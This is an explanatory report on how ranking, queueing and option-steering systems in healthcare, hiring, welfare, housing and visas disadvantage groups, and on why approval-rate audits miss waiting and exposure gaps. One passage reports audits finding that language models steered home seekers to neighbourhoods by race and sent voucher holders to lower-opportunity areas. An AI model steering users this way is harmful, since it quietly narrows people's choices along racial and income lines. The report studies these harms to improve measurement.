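# Harms from AI systems that rank, queue or steer people, and how to measure them

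## Ranking, queueing and steering people, and the harms they cause

An *ordering system* is software that sets the order in which people receive a service or appear on a list, or picks the options each person sees, without itself approving or refusing anyone. For example, a triage score puts one patient ahead of another in an emergency department, a recruiter's search tool lists two hundred applicants from the best match to the worst, and a chatbot names five neighbourhoods to a family looking for a home and leaves out the rest.

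The usual test for bias in software is an *approval audit*, which compares how often each group gets a favourable yes-or-no outcome. This suits a system that grants loans, but a system that ranks, queues or steers people can pass the test while one group waits for weeks, appears on the fourth page of results or is told only about poorer neighbourhoods.

### Queues, ranked lists and choices of options

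In a *queue*, everyone wants the same service and the system determines when each person gets it. Each person experiences this as a *wait*, the time from joining the queue to the start of service. Many queues have *priority classes*, groups whose members are all served before anyone in a lower group. Emergency departments sort patients by urgency in this way.

Some queues are harder to recognise because every patient has an appointment. Software may help an outpatient clinic choose each patient's slot, and patients who share a slot will probably wait longer. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, makes a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York run the model when staff book an appointment and again every night in the week before it. Staff who see a high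 predicted risk may book another patient into the same slot.

A *ranked list* orders people, or the things they sell and publish, for somebody else to read. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) treats such a list as a way of dividing up its readers' limited attention. *Exposure* is the attention a person can expect from their position in the list. It shrinks further down because of *position bias*, the tendency of readers to look less at lower positions, whatever is there. Hiring software is the standard example. It returns an ordered shortlist without a separate verdict on each candidate, so fairness definitions that suit yes-or-no classifiers apply to it only imperfectly, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) examines a platform for one-off work shifts, where the chance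 that a user marked a recommended listing as a favourite was about 10 percentage points lower in sixteenth place than in first. The order was not randomised, so part of the drop may come from better listings being nearer the top rather than from position bias.

A system that makes a *choice of options* gives someone looking for homes, jobs or appointment times a handful of them, sometimes without ranking them. The danger is *steering*, which means directing members of different groups to different options although each could have had the others. The term has long been used in American housing, where estate agents sent black and white buyers to different districts. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven language models of the 2024–25 generation to recommend zip codes in four American cities. In the simplest version of the test, they changed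 only the race that the home seeker stated. In all four cities, some models pointed black and white home seekers towards areas where their own race was in the majority. Some did the same with Hispanic home seekers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York.

### Order matters when something is scarce

Coming last on a clinic's list matters only because the clinic can't see everyone at once. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) expresses this as a simple rule for public services, in which an agency ranks categories of people and serves them in order until its budget runs out. People in the category where the money runs out have an equal chance at what remains, while everyone in a higher category gets the service and everyone in a lower one gets nothing.

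In a made-up example of the rule, an agency has 100 applicants, half from the east of the city and half from the west. It places 20 people from the east and 10 from the west in its high-priority band, 20 from each side in the middle band, and 10 from the east and 20 from the west in the low band.

| Places available | Share of the east served | Share of the west served | East's share divided by west's |
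|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 27% | 13% | 2.0 |

Only the number of places changes from row to row. The ranking stays the same, and two people in the same band always have the same chance as each other. An auditor who checked this agency when it had plenty of places would find no difference between east and west, but after a budget cut would find people in the east twice as likely to get help.

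More accurate prediction can widen the gap between groups' chances of selection. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) showed that when two groups have different average risk scores, the ratio of their chances of selection grows roughly exponentially as places become scarcer. It grows faster when the score tracks the underlying risk more closely, because random errors in the score lift fewer people from the lower-scoring group over the cutoff. When they added artificial noise to risk scores built from American cancer records and from the case notes of a Toronto child welfare agency, the gaps shrank as their formula predicts. Such a gap need not be unjust. In the cancer data, the average predicted risk of death within five years was 42% for black patients and 33% for white patients, so a hospital that put the highest risks first would see proportionally more black patients early,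 and might be right to do so.

The resource that runs short depends on the form of ordering. In a queue it is staff time, and waits grow steeply as the load (the share of service capacity that arriving demand uses up) gets close to 100%. In a ranked list it is the reader's attention, since a recruiter with an hour and two hundred names will not read them all. When a chatbot answers with five zip codes, the places in its answer are limited, and so are districts with good schools and reasonable rents. Moving one person up a queue or a list moves someone else down. In all these settings, giving the resource to one person leaves less for the others, as Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) stress in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*.

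### What happens to the people at the back

The plainest harm is a longer wait. The best-documented example is medical scheduling, where the software refuses nobody. Clinics lose money when patients miss appointments, so some give two patients the same time and count on one staying away. Scheduling software predicts each patient's chance of missing the appointment, then looks for the timetable that minimizes a combined measure of patients' waiting, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) showed that the best timetable by this measure puts the patients with the highest predicted risk into the double-booked slots or directly after them. At the large specialty clinic the paper studied, black patients missed more appointments than others. On that clinic's data, state-of-the-art scheduling made black patients wait about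 30% longer than other patients. A black patient who always arrives on time can therefore wait longer because of other people's missed appointments.

This can happen even when the prediction is accurate. In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) describe forecasts that are technically accurate for the data but lead to longer waits when the scheduling step acts on them. They add that in extreme cases a patient in a bad slot may not see the doctor at all.

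Delay can harm people in much the same way as refusal. A receptionist or program that is biased against some callers may give them later appointments as easily as turn them away. *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments* raises this possibility for telephone booking in the United States. Its review of earlier work found that black and Hispanic patients wait longer on average than white patients at the doctor's office and in the emergency department, and it says these delays probably worsen health.

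*Abandonment* means leaving a queue before service starts. Emergency departments record these patients as having "left without being seen". *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage. Where remote triage shortened the time to a first assessment by 15% to 40%, studies also reported that the share of patients who left without being seen fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. If software moves a group back in the queue, more of that group should leave, but the review can't confirm this because its findings on equity are projections from assumptions, not observed outcomes for different groups.

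In a ranked list, the matching harm is that nobody looks at a person's application. A candidate ranked 150th gets no rejection that anyone could count, and her application probably goes unread. She can't tell whether the recruiter disliked it or never scrolled that far.

Steering sends people to a worse option, and they may be the last to notice because they get prompt, polite suggestions. An earlier audit of GPT-4 by Liu and colleagues, which Samad and colleagues built on, found that the model often sent people with federal housing vouchers to areas of lower opportunity. A voucher holder who reads such an answer sees five real neighbourhoods and has nothing to compare them with.

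### When the top of the list is the bad place

Being ranked first benefits a patient waiting for care but burdens someone on a list of people to investigate for fraud. The arithmetic of ranking is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to establish how a high rank affects people before deciding which group is worse off.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Requests with high scores go to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, reports that non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have a request flagged. Staff declined flagged requests from the two groups at practically the same rate, so non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely to have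 a request flagged and then approved, as happens when an honest claimant comes under suspicion. The median claimant in that position was paid the day after asking, while the median claimant whose request no fraud check had picked out was paid the same day. DWP called the effect on payment times minimal, but the median doesn't show how long the longest delays were, and even a day's delay matters to someone with no money for food.

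The flags were also less accurate for older claimants. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be under review as those aged 35 to 44, but staff were only 0.58 times as likely to decline their flagged requests. DWP said it would retrain the model.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, looked into the same model and closed its inquiry in August 2026. According to IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had satisfied it that the model does not use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor. The 2.27 still stands, because a model can flag one group more often without using any field that names the group. In November 2026, DWP was testing AI that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff still making every decision, according to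 IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for further investigation. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists it as using 15 data points. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city put considerable effort into making the system fair, but its own pilot found it neither fair nor effective.

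Within one system, attention can also be good for some people and bad for others. In *Signed Exposure*, Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) studied software agents that start conversations on behalf of dating-app users. They used a survey of 2,499 users of one platform, in which women were on average less willing than men to talk to another person's agent. If the agents contact the most willing tenth of women and the most willing tenth of men, women receive 1.69 times as much unwanted contact per head as men. To equalise unwanted contact, the agents would have to approach women at 0.7 times the rate for men. The operator therefore has to choose between equal contact and equal unwanted contact.

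Sometimes the burden comes from what staff do with the score. At Mount Sinai, staff may respond to a high no-show score by overbooking the patient's slot, which crowds the waiting room, or by phoning the patient as extra outreach. The same patients would be ranked first under either policy.

### Equal approvals, unequal waits

Approval audits rely mainly on two numbers. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. New York City's law on automated hiring tools uses both.

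A hypothetical housing office has 200 eligible applicants, 100 in Group A and 100 in Group B, and approves all of them. Its software sets the order in which caseworkers open the files, and ranks files higher if they include a reference from a current landlord. People in Group B more often live in hostels or with relatives, and many have no landlord to ask. The median wait is 10 days in Group A and 40 days in Group B.

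Both groups have a selection rate of 100%, so the impact ratio is 1 and the audit finds no disparity, even though half of Group B spent more than 40 days waiting in a hostel or on a sofa. The calculation doesn't include dates, so differences in waiting time can't affect it.

When people give up waiting, the harm can grow without lowering the measured approval rate. Suppose 12 of Group B's 100 applicants give up before a caseworker opens their files, and the office records them as withdrawn. If an auditor counts only decided cases, the approval rate is still 100%, with 88 approvals out of 88. Counting everyone who applied lowers the rate to 88% and gives an impact ratio of 0.88, but this still doesn't measure how long the other 88 waited.

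A gap in waiting times does not prove unfairness either. If most of Group A had been facing eviction that week, the office might have been right to take them first. Andreswari et al. (2026) state in *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* that differences in waiting times between groups in emergency care should reflect only clinical need. By the same principle, differences in need would have to explain the housing office's 30-day gap, and a landlord's reference is a poor sign of need. Having one may even suggest less need, because people without one are often homeless.

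American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination that may apply here. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more and lacks sufficient justification. If the office had set its software to open one race's files first, that would be disparate treatment. The reference rule doesn't mention race, so if Group B is a racial minority, the complaint would be one of disparate impact. Much would then depend on why the office thought a landlord's letter should decide who waits.

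## What bias audits calculate and what they leave out

Two American texts set out how to calculate an approval audit in hiring. Federal guidelines from 1978 contain the *four-fifths rule*, a threshold at which a difference in selection rates becomes suspicious. New York City's much newer Local Law 144 requires employers to publish similar ratios for automated hiring tools. Both cover scores and rankings to some extent, but neither includes a measure of whose application gets read first.

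### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies jointly adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Suppose an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 21 of 100 female applicants. The impact ratio is the women's hiring rate divided by the men's, 21% / 30%, or 0.7. The agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that the process works against people of one race, sex or ethnic group. The employer must then normally show that its process is valid, meaning that it measures or predicts how well people do the job.

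The threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged more applicants from one group than from another. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference could easily be due to chance. Larger employers should run the check at least once a year.

If a hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies don't normally expect employers to examine its separate steps. If a ranking tool pushes women down the list but the employer hires enough women through staff referrals to make up the difference, the agencies would probably leave the tool alone. A rejected applicant might still be able to sue over the tool, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that good overall totals are no defence to a lawsuit over one step.

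The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to them from its hiring rules, effective 31 July, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports. None of this changes the Civil Rights Act, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it, as the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick pointed out in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

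### Ranking needs stronger evidence than a pass mark

Under the Guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass-or-fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking people by their scores. If ranking has a greater adverse impact than a suitable pass mark would, the employer needs evidence that supports ranking.

An employer's records might show that clerks who type fewer than 40 words a minute can't keep up, which supports a pass mark of 40 on a typing test. The same records might contain no evidence that clerks who type 90 words a minute do the job better than those who type 70. In that case the employer has grounds for rejecting the slowest typists but not for hiring the fastest first.

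This part of the Guidelines is the most relevant to ordering, and it would apply well to software that scores CVs. But the measure of impact is still the selection rate, which ignores how long an applicant waits for an offer. The Guidelines also exclude recruitment practices, so an employer could argue that they don't cover software that ranks online profiles for a recruiter to approach.

### New York's scoring rate

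Local Law 144 covers software that an employer or employment agency uses to screen candidates for jobs and promotions in New York City. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply with it.

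Where a tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. Many tools produce a score instead, and for these the city uses a *scoring rate*, the share of a group scoring above the median of everyone in the sample. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor can calculate it without knowing how any employer uses the scores, but it does not reflect the order of the people above the median.

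A made-up vacancy shows how much the impact ratio can hide. Software ranks 50 applicants from Group A and 50 from Group B from 1 to 100. Group A holds ranks 1 to 20 and 46 to 50, and Group B holds ranks 21 to 45. Each group therefore has 25 people above the median and a scoring rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The recruiter starts at the top and stops when she has enough good candidates, so she may never reach anyone in Group B.

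| Files the recruiter opens | Opened from Group A | Opened from Group B | Lower group's share divided by higher group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 20 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1.0 |

If she opens 20 files, she sees nobody from Group B. The city's calculation corresponds to the bottom row, where she opens exactly half the files, and it would be a fair test of an employer who did that. Measures of exposure would show the difference between the groups.

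The four-fifths rule might reveal the problem in this case where the scoring rate doesn't. If the recruiter opens 20 files and hires five people, all from Group A, Group B's selection rate is zero. But if she had drawn five names from the 100 at random, there would have been about a 6% chance of all five coming from the same group. Statisticians usually want that figure to be below 5%, so the employer could argue that the numbers are too small to prove anything. The files she opened are much stronger evidence, because the chance of 20 random picks all coming from one group is less than one in five million. An auditor with a record of which files she opened can find the problem after one vacancy, using the same division.

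The employer may also be able to argue that the law doesn't apply to its tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A recruiter who reads from the top of a ranked list and then makes up her own mind might say that she does none of these, even though the software's ranking determined which 20 people she considered.

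### How the city has enforced its law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

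DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

*Null Compliance* (2024) found that, of 391 employers, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to candidates in the law's early months. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer may not use a tool the law covers or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition. Stricter enforcement should lead to more published audits, but it wouldn't help Group B in the example, because the employer there could commission a faultless audit and still publish a ratio of 1.0.

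### Unfinished cases and busy weeks

Auditors in hiring and other services often work from a file of decisions that leaves out people who are still waiting. Suppose 60 people from each of two groups apply for a benefit. On the day of the audit, the agency has decided 50 of Group A's cases and approved 25. It has decided only 30 of Group B's cases and approved 15. Both groups have an approval rate of 50% of decided cases, so the impact ratio is 1.0, although half of Group B has no answer yet.

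Dividing approvals by everyone who applied gives 42% for Group A and 25% for Group B, a ratio of 0.6. This exaggerates the gap in approvals, because the agency will presumably approve some of the cases still open. If it approves half of them, the two groups will have the same approval rate, and the only harm to Group B will be the longer wait, which neither calculation measures.

The four-fifths threshold may also miss people who give up. The 12 withdrawals at the housing office lowered its impact ratio only to 0.88, well above 0.8.

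An annual audit is also a poor guide to busy periods, because scarcity widens gaps in waiting time as well as gaps in who gets a place. Suppose an office receives 50 files on a Monday, and its software puts 25 files from Group A ahead of 25 from Group B. If the staff can open 50 files a day, they open them all on Monday and the order does no harm. If they can open only 10 a day, Group A waits 0.8 working days on average and Group B waits 3.2. At five a day, the average waits are 2 and 7 working days.

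An audit of the scores would produce the same result at all three speeds, while an audit of waiting times would produce different results. But a yearly average of waiting times would hide differences between the busy and quiet seasons.

### Testing the score instead of the service

Staff can act on the same score in different ways, as with the no-show predictions at Mount Sinai. If one nurse follows a triage score exactly and another moves patients up when they look unwell, their patients could wait very different lengths of time, even though the software's audit result is the same.

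Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives an example from Kentucky, where white defendants gained more than black defendants after judges began to use a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson (2018) traced the difference to the judges. Those in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than those in racially mixed urban areas, while within any one county releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the score alone could not have found this, because the gap came from where judges chose to use it.

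The same thing could easily happen with a ranked list. Two recruiters may buy the same software, but one may sort by score and the other by date of application. Ordering systems are especially prone to this problem because their output is rarely a decision. Staff must accept or override an approval tool's yes or no, but they can start anywhere in a list and may leave no record of where they stopped.

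### Rules that do name order

Some European rules deal with ordering directly. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending out police, firefighters or medical help, or triage emergency patients. Here the legislators were plainly concerned with who gets help first, since dispatchers aren't expected to refuse an ambulance outright. The list also covers software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates.

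The Act will require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, look for bias in their data, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. It has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule for waiting times, so a developer or hospital must decide for itself how large a gap between groups is too large. The logs may be the most useful part for auditors, who could use them to reconstruct each caller's or patient's place in the queue, if the system recorded it.

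These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date for the Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 (see the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could matter a good deal for triage, because a hospital can't compare waits between ethnic groups if it can't lawfully use data on ethnicity.

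The EU's Digital Services Act places a lighter duty on online platforms, which must explain the main parameters behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. A seller or job applicant might learn that recent activity counts for a lot, but not whether people like them rank lower than others.

### Are the statistical tests worth running?

Narayanan argues that research on fair algorithms has largely been answering the wrong question. "Is this algorithm fair?" can be about the statistical properties of the software, such as whether two groups have equal scores or error rates. These are easy to calculate but only loosely connected to what happens to people. The question can also be about the whole process, including the staff, the rules and the chance to appeal, and nobody can answer that by examining the software alone. The category error in his title is to answer the first question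 and assume that this settles the second.

His main example is hiring. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that the same candidate scored much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that shuffled applicants at random would do well on any large bias audit because it would be equally inaccurate for every group. The New York audit has the same weakness because it doesn't check whether high scorers do the job better.

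He also complains that people often lack explanations and appeals, and reformers have found these harder to win than a fix for a statistical gap. Their absence is a particular problem when systems put people in order, because someone placed low on a list has received no refusal to dispute.

Narayanan also thinks that some disputes are political and that no formula can settle them. In 2016 a news investigation looked at the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery, which the company said it chose based on cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Narayanan thinks how much of that gap Amazon ought to close is a matter for public debate. Even so, the case suggests that simple statistics are useful when they measure the right thing, since comparing the percentages of white and black residents who could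 get the faster service was enough to show the problem.

Narayanan accepts that a few bias findings have led to changes. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool that marked women down, British police altered a risk tool that picked out too many people from poorer areas, and Facebook changed how it delivers some advertisements. The Facebook case concerned who sees an advertisement, not approvals. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes, but the scrutiny depended on figures.

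A large part of the case for keeping approval tests is that they need only two counts for each group, so an employer, a journalist and a court can all check the same sum. They also catch outright refusal, which is still the most serious thing that many systems do to people. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the law behind the tests in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the Civil Rights Act makes employers answer whether a screening device measures what the job requires, a question that suits software as well as paper tests. Until Congress passes new laws on AI, she regards existing civil rights law as one of the few ways to hold employers to account. Employers also still have reason to monitor their systems after the Justice Department's June opinion. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo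 Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that the opinion is no "free pass" to stop.

The approval test does harm when people stop investigating once a tool passes. Under the Guidelines, an employer with no adverse impact has no duty to show that its test is valid, so no one may ever ask Burrows's question about a ranking tool with healthy totals. An auditor can reduce that risk with little extra work by repeating the same calculation for an earlier stage of the process, to find, for example, the share of each group whose files a recruiter opened, or the share of each group's patients whom a doctor saw within an hour.

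## How the order is set and whether it follows need

To compare groups at an earlier stage of a process, an auditor has to find the stages first. Six things can decide a person's place in an ordering system:

- the score
- the cut-offs that divide scores into bands
- the tie-break, which orders people with equal scores
- the moment when the system re-sorts its list
- overrides by staff
- the point where capacity runs out

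Any one of these can put a group at the back even if the other five treat everyone alike. The auditor first writes down how each one works and who controls it, then tests whether the score follows need.

Researchers and government inspectors have described in detail a system that ranks homeless Americans for housing and another that sorted applications for British visas.

### A questionnaire and a traffic light

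American communities have far fewer subsidised homes than homeless people. The federal housing department (HUD) requires each area's homelessness planning body (its *Continuum of Care*) to use a standard assessment so that those in greatest need come first. Many areas chose the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which the consultancy OrgCode and the charity Community Solutions launched in 2013. An interviewer asks about housing history, health, drug use and daily life, and the answers add up to a score from 0 to 17. The tool became an "industry leader", according to the National Alliance to End Homelessness' *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (2022).

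The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced its *streaming tool* in 2015. The tool rated each visa application red, amber or green for risk, and an official then decided whether to grant the visa. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a digital rights group, began a legal challenge. The Home Office dropped the tool that August, before a court had ruled, but denied that it was discriminatory (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020).

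### What goes into the score

The VI-SPDAT relies on what people say about themselves. Reporting a drug problem or a mental illness raises the score, so someone who keeps quiet about one ranks lower. Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, quote an interviewer in Minnesota who found some of the questions "incriminating". Another said staff used to advise people to appear free of problems if they wanted a place, and now had to ask the same people to be completely honest.

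Wilkey and colleagues compared scores by race in the areas around Portland, Seattle and Roanoke, using assessments from 2014 to 2018. Among single adults, 34.9% of white people scored high enough for the most intensive help, against 31.0% of people of colour. For families, the difference was not significant. Race predicted how single adults answered in 11 of the questionnaire's 16 parts, and white people were more likely to gain the point in eight of those 11.

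People of colour had 24% lower odds of getting a high score, an odds ratio of 0.76. The report says they were 32% less likely to get one, but that figure comes from inverting the ratio. Comparing the plain percentages gives an impact ratio of 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The gap also doesn't prove that the questionnaire was wrong, because white adults in these areas may have been in greater need. The researchers worked only from the assessments, so they had no separate measure of need to check this.

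The streaming tool used the applicant's nationality, age, occupation, sponsor, reason for travel and travel history, along with twelve months of data on immigration offences by similar applicants. David Bolt, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, lists these inputs in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (2020).

The Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities and automatically gave a red rating to visa applicants from any of them. It could add a nationality whose citizens had many "adverse events", which included visa refusals. Officials refused red-rated applications more often, and those refusals then helped to keep the nationality on the list. An auditor who finds a loop like this can't use refusals as evidence that the rating was right.

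### Where the bands begin

A person who scores 8 or more on the VI-SPDAT qualifies for permanent supportive housing, a long-term home with support services. A score of 4 to 7 leads to a short-term rent subsidy, and anyone below 4 gets no housing. One answer can decide whether someone gets a permanent home or a few months' rent. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* that the designers did not derive the weights or cut-offs from data on what happened to people after they got help. The cut-offs also don't account for how many homes become free.

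An auditor should count the people just below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 8 and a group has many members at 7 but few at 8, a small change in one question's wording could affect the group more than a large change in the average score.

The streaming tool's bands determined how much time an official spent on a file. Staff at the Croydon visa centre had a daily target of 75 visitor applications if they were green, 35 if amber and 25 if red (Bolt, 2017, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*). In a seven-hour day, that allows less than six minutes for a green file and about 17 for a red one. When someone temporarily removed one question from the tool, some applications that would normally have been green came out amber, and staff had to do extra checks on them.

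After August 2020 the Home Office sorted visitor applications into "complex" and "non-complex" instead. Under the first version, an application was non-complex if it met three of four conditions:

- the applicant had travelled to or lived in certain countries in the past five years
- the trip would cost no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income
- the applicant or their sponsor had been in work for two years
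- the stay would be shorter than a month

These conditions don't mention nationality, but the second is harder for people from poorer countries to meet. David Neal (2023), Bolt's successor as chief inspector, records in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that in October 2021 the Home Office also brought back a list of nationalities that could face closer examination.

Complex cases went to more senior staff and took longer. Neal's inspectors looked at applications received on 1 November 2022. Officials decided 92% of the non-complex ones within the published target of 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones. All standard applicants had paid the same fee. In its equality assessments, the Home Office had said that the routing would have little or no effect on service times, but the inspectors rejected this. The assessments covered whether the rules treated nationalities differently,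 but apparently nobody checked the claim about service times against application and decision dates.

### Equal scores and old lists

The VI-SPDAT has 18 possible scores. Los Angeles County has more than 75,000 homeless people, so if all of them took the survey, an average of over 4,000 people would share each score. Much of the order would then depend on the rule for choosing among people with the same score.

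The obvious tie-break is first come, first served, which Tang and colleagues adopt for the waiting lists in their proposed policy. This order depends on when a person joined the list, which they may not control. In San Diego, outreach workers can give the survey at the first meeting or a later one, once they have built trust, according to the Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025). Two people who became homeless on the same day could therefore have survey dates months apart. If people in one group take longer to trust outreach workers, a tie-break by survey date will put them behind.

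A finer scale produces fewer ties. Racine CoC's *Racine CE Homeless Assessment 2023* (2023) describes a 103-point replacement for the VI-SPDAT in Racine, Wisconsin. A one-point difference on that scale will put one person ahead of another, even though it may reflect only how somebody felt on the day of the assessment.

Racine's changeover also shows why the date of a list matters. Staff ran the old priority lists on the morning of Wednesday 13 December 2023 and used them to fill any openings until the new lists came out, expected the following Monday. Someone who took the new assessment on Thursday could not have been on the list used to fill an opening that Friday, whatever their score.

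In the Liverpool visa centre, staff who assigned work received an updated list only twice a day. If a junior official decided between updates that an application was complex, nobody senior could take it up until the next morning. The Home Office also updated the streaming tool every quarter with new data on immigration offences, so two identical applications on either side of an update could have received different colour ratings. An auditor needs a saved copy of the list from each re-sort, because the current list doesn't show the earlier order.

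### When staff depart from the score

OrgCode says the VI-SPDAT was only ever an aid, pointing to the words "Decision Assistance Tool" in its name, and complains that many communities relied on the score alone to match people with homes. In Los Angeles, according to Tang and colleagues, case managers decide on the match after looking at the score and the answers. An audit of the questionnaire would be close to an audit of the outcome where the score alone decides the match, but not where case managers decide. *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight* (Soonavala and Tracey, 2025) calls for closer study of how frontline workers use these scores.

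Officials using the streaming tool needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one when there was no adverse information. They did not need it for decisions that followed the rating. Bolt warned in 2017 of "confirmation bias", meaning that staff might look for evidence that fitted the colour and give too little weight to the rest. When his inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions.

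His figures for Croydon in January and February 2017 cover 23,643 visitor applications.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96% | 4% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81% | 19% |
| Red | 6,421 | 49% | 51% |

Foxglove argued that the difference in outcomes between green and red applications showed that the rating influenced decisions. The same difference would appear if the tool simply predicted well, so the table can't show which explanation is right. Staff went against the rating more than 3,600 times in the two months. Among applications to settle in Britain, they granted 72% of those rated red but only 62.5% of those rated amber, although red was meant to indicate higher risk. After a later inspection, Bolt was satisfied that officials did not refuse red applications automatically, but less sure that they considered each green one on its merits. Green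 applicants may therefore have been getting the benefit of the doubt, which would put red applicants at a disadvantage.

An override can also delay a person's application. Under the system that replaced the streaming tool, junior officials could pass a non-complex application to a senior colleague. Of the 529 applications from 1 November 2022 that they passed on, 66% took longer than 15 working days. Staff at one centre noticed that they often had to do this with applications from certain overseas offices, and began sending everything from those offices to senior officials whatever the software's result. This went against the published policy.

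### The last person served

A VI-SPDAT score of 8 puts someone in the band for permanent supportive housing, but a home may not be available. Tang and colleagues cite a count of about 28,600 permanent housing places in Los Angeles County, many of which already have tenants. The practical cut-off is the score of the last person to get a home, which may be well above 8 and changes as homes become free. The auditor should calculate it for each month from the records of who moved in. If the practical cut-off is 12, a gap between groups at 8 has little effect on who gets a home compared with a gap at 12.

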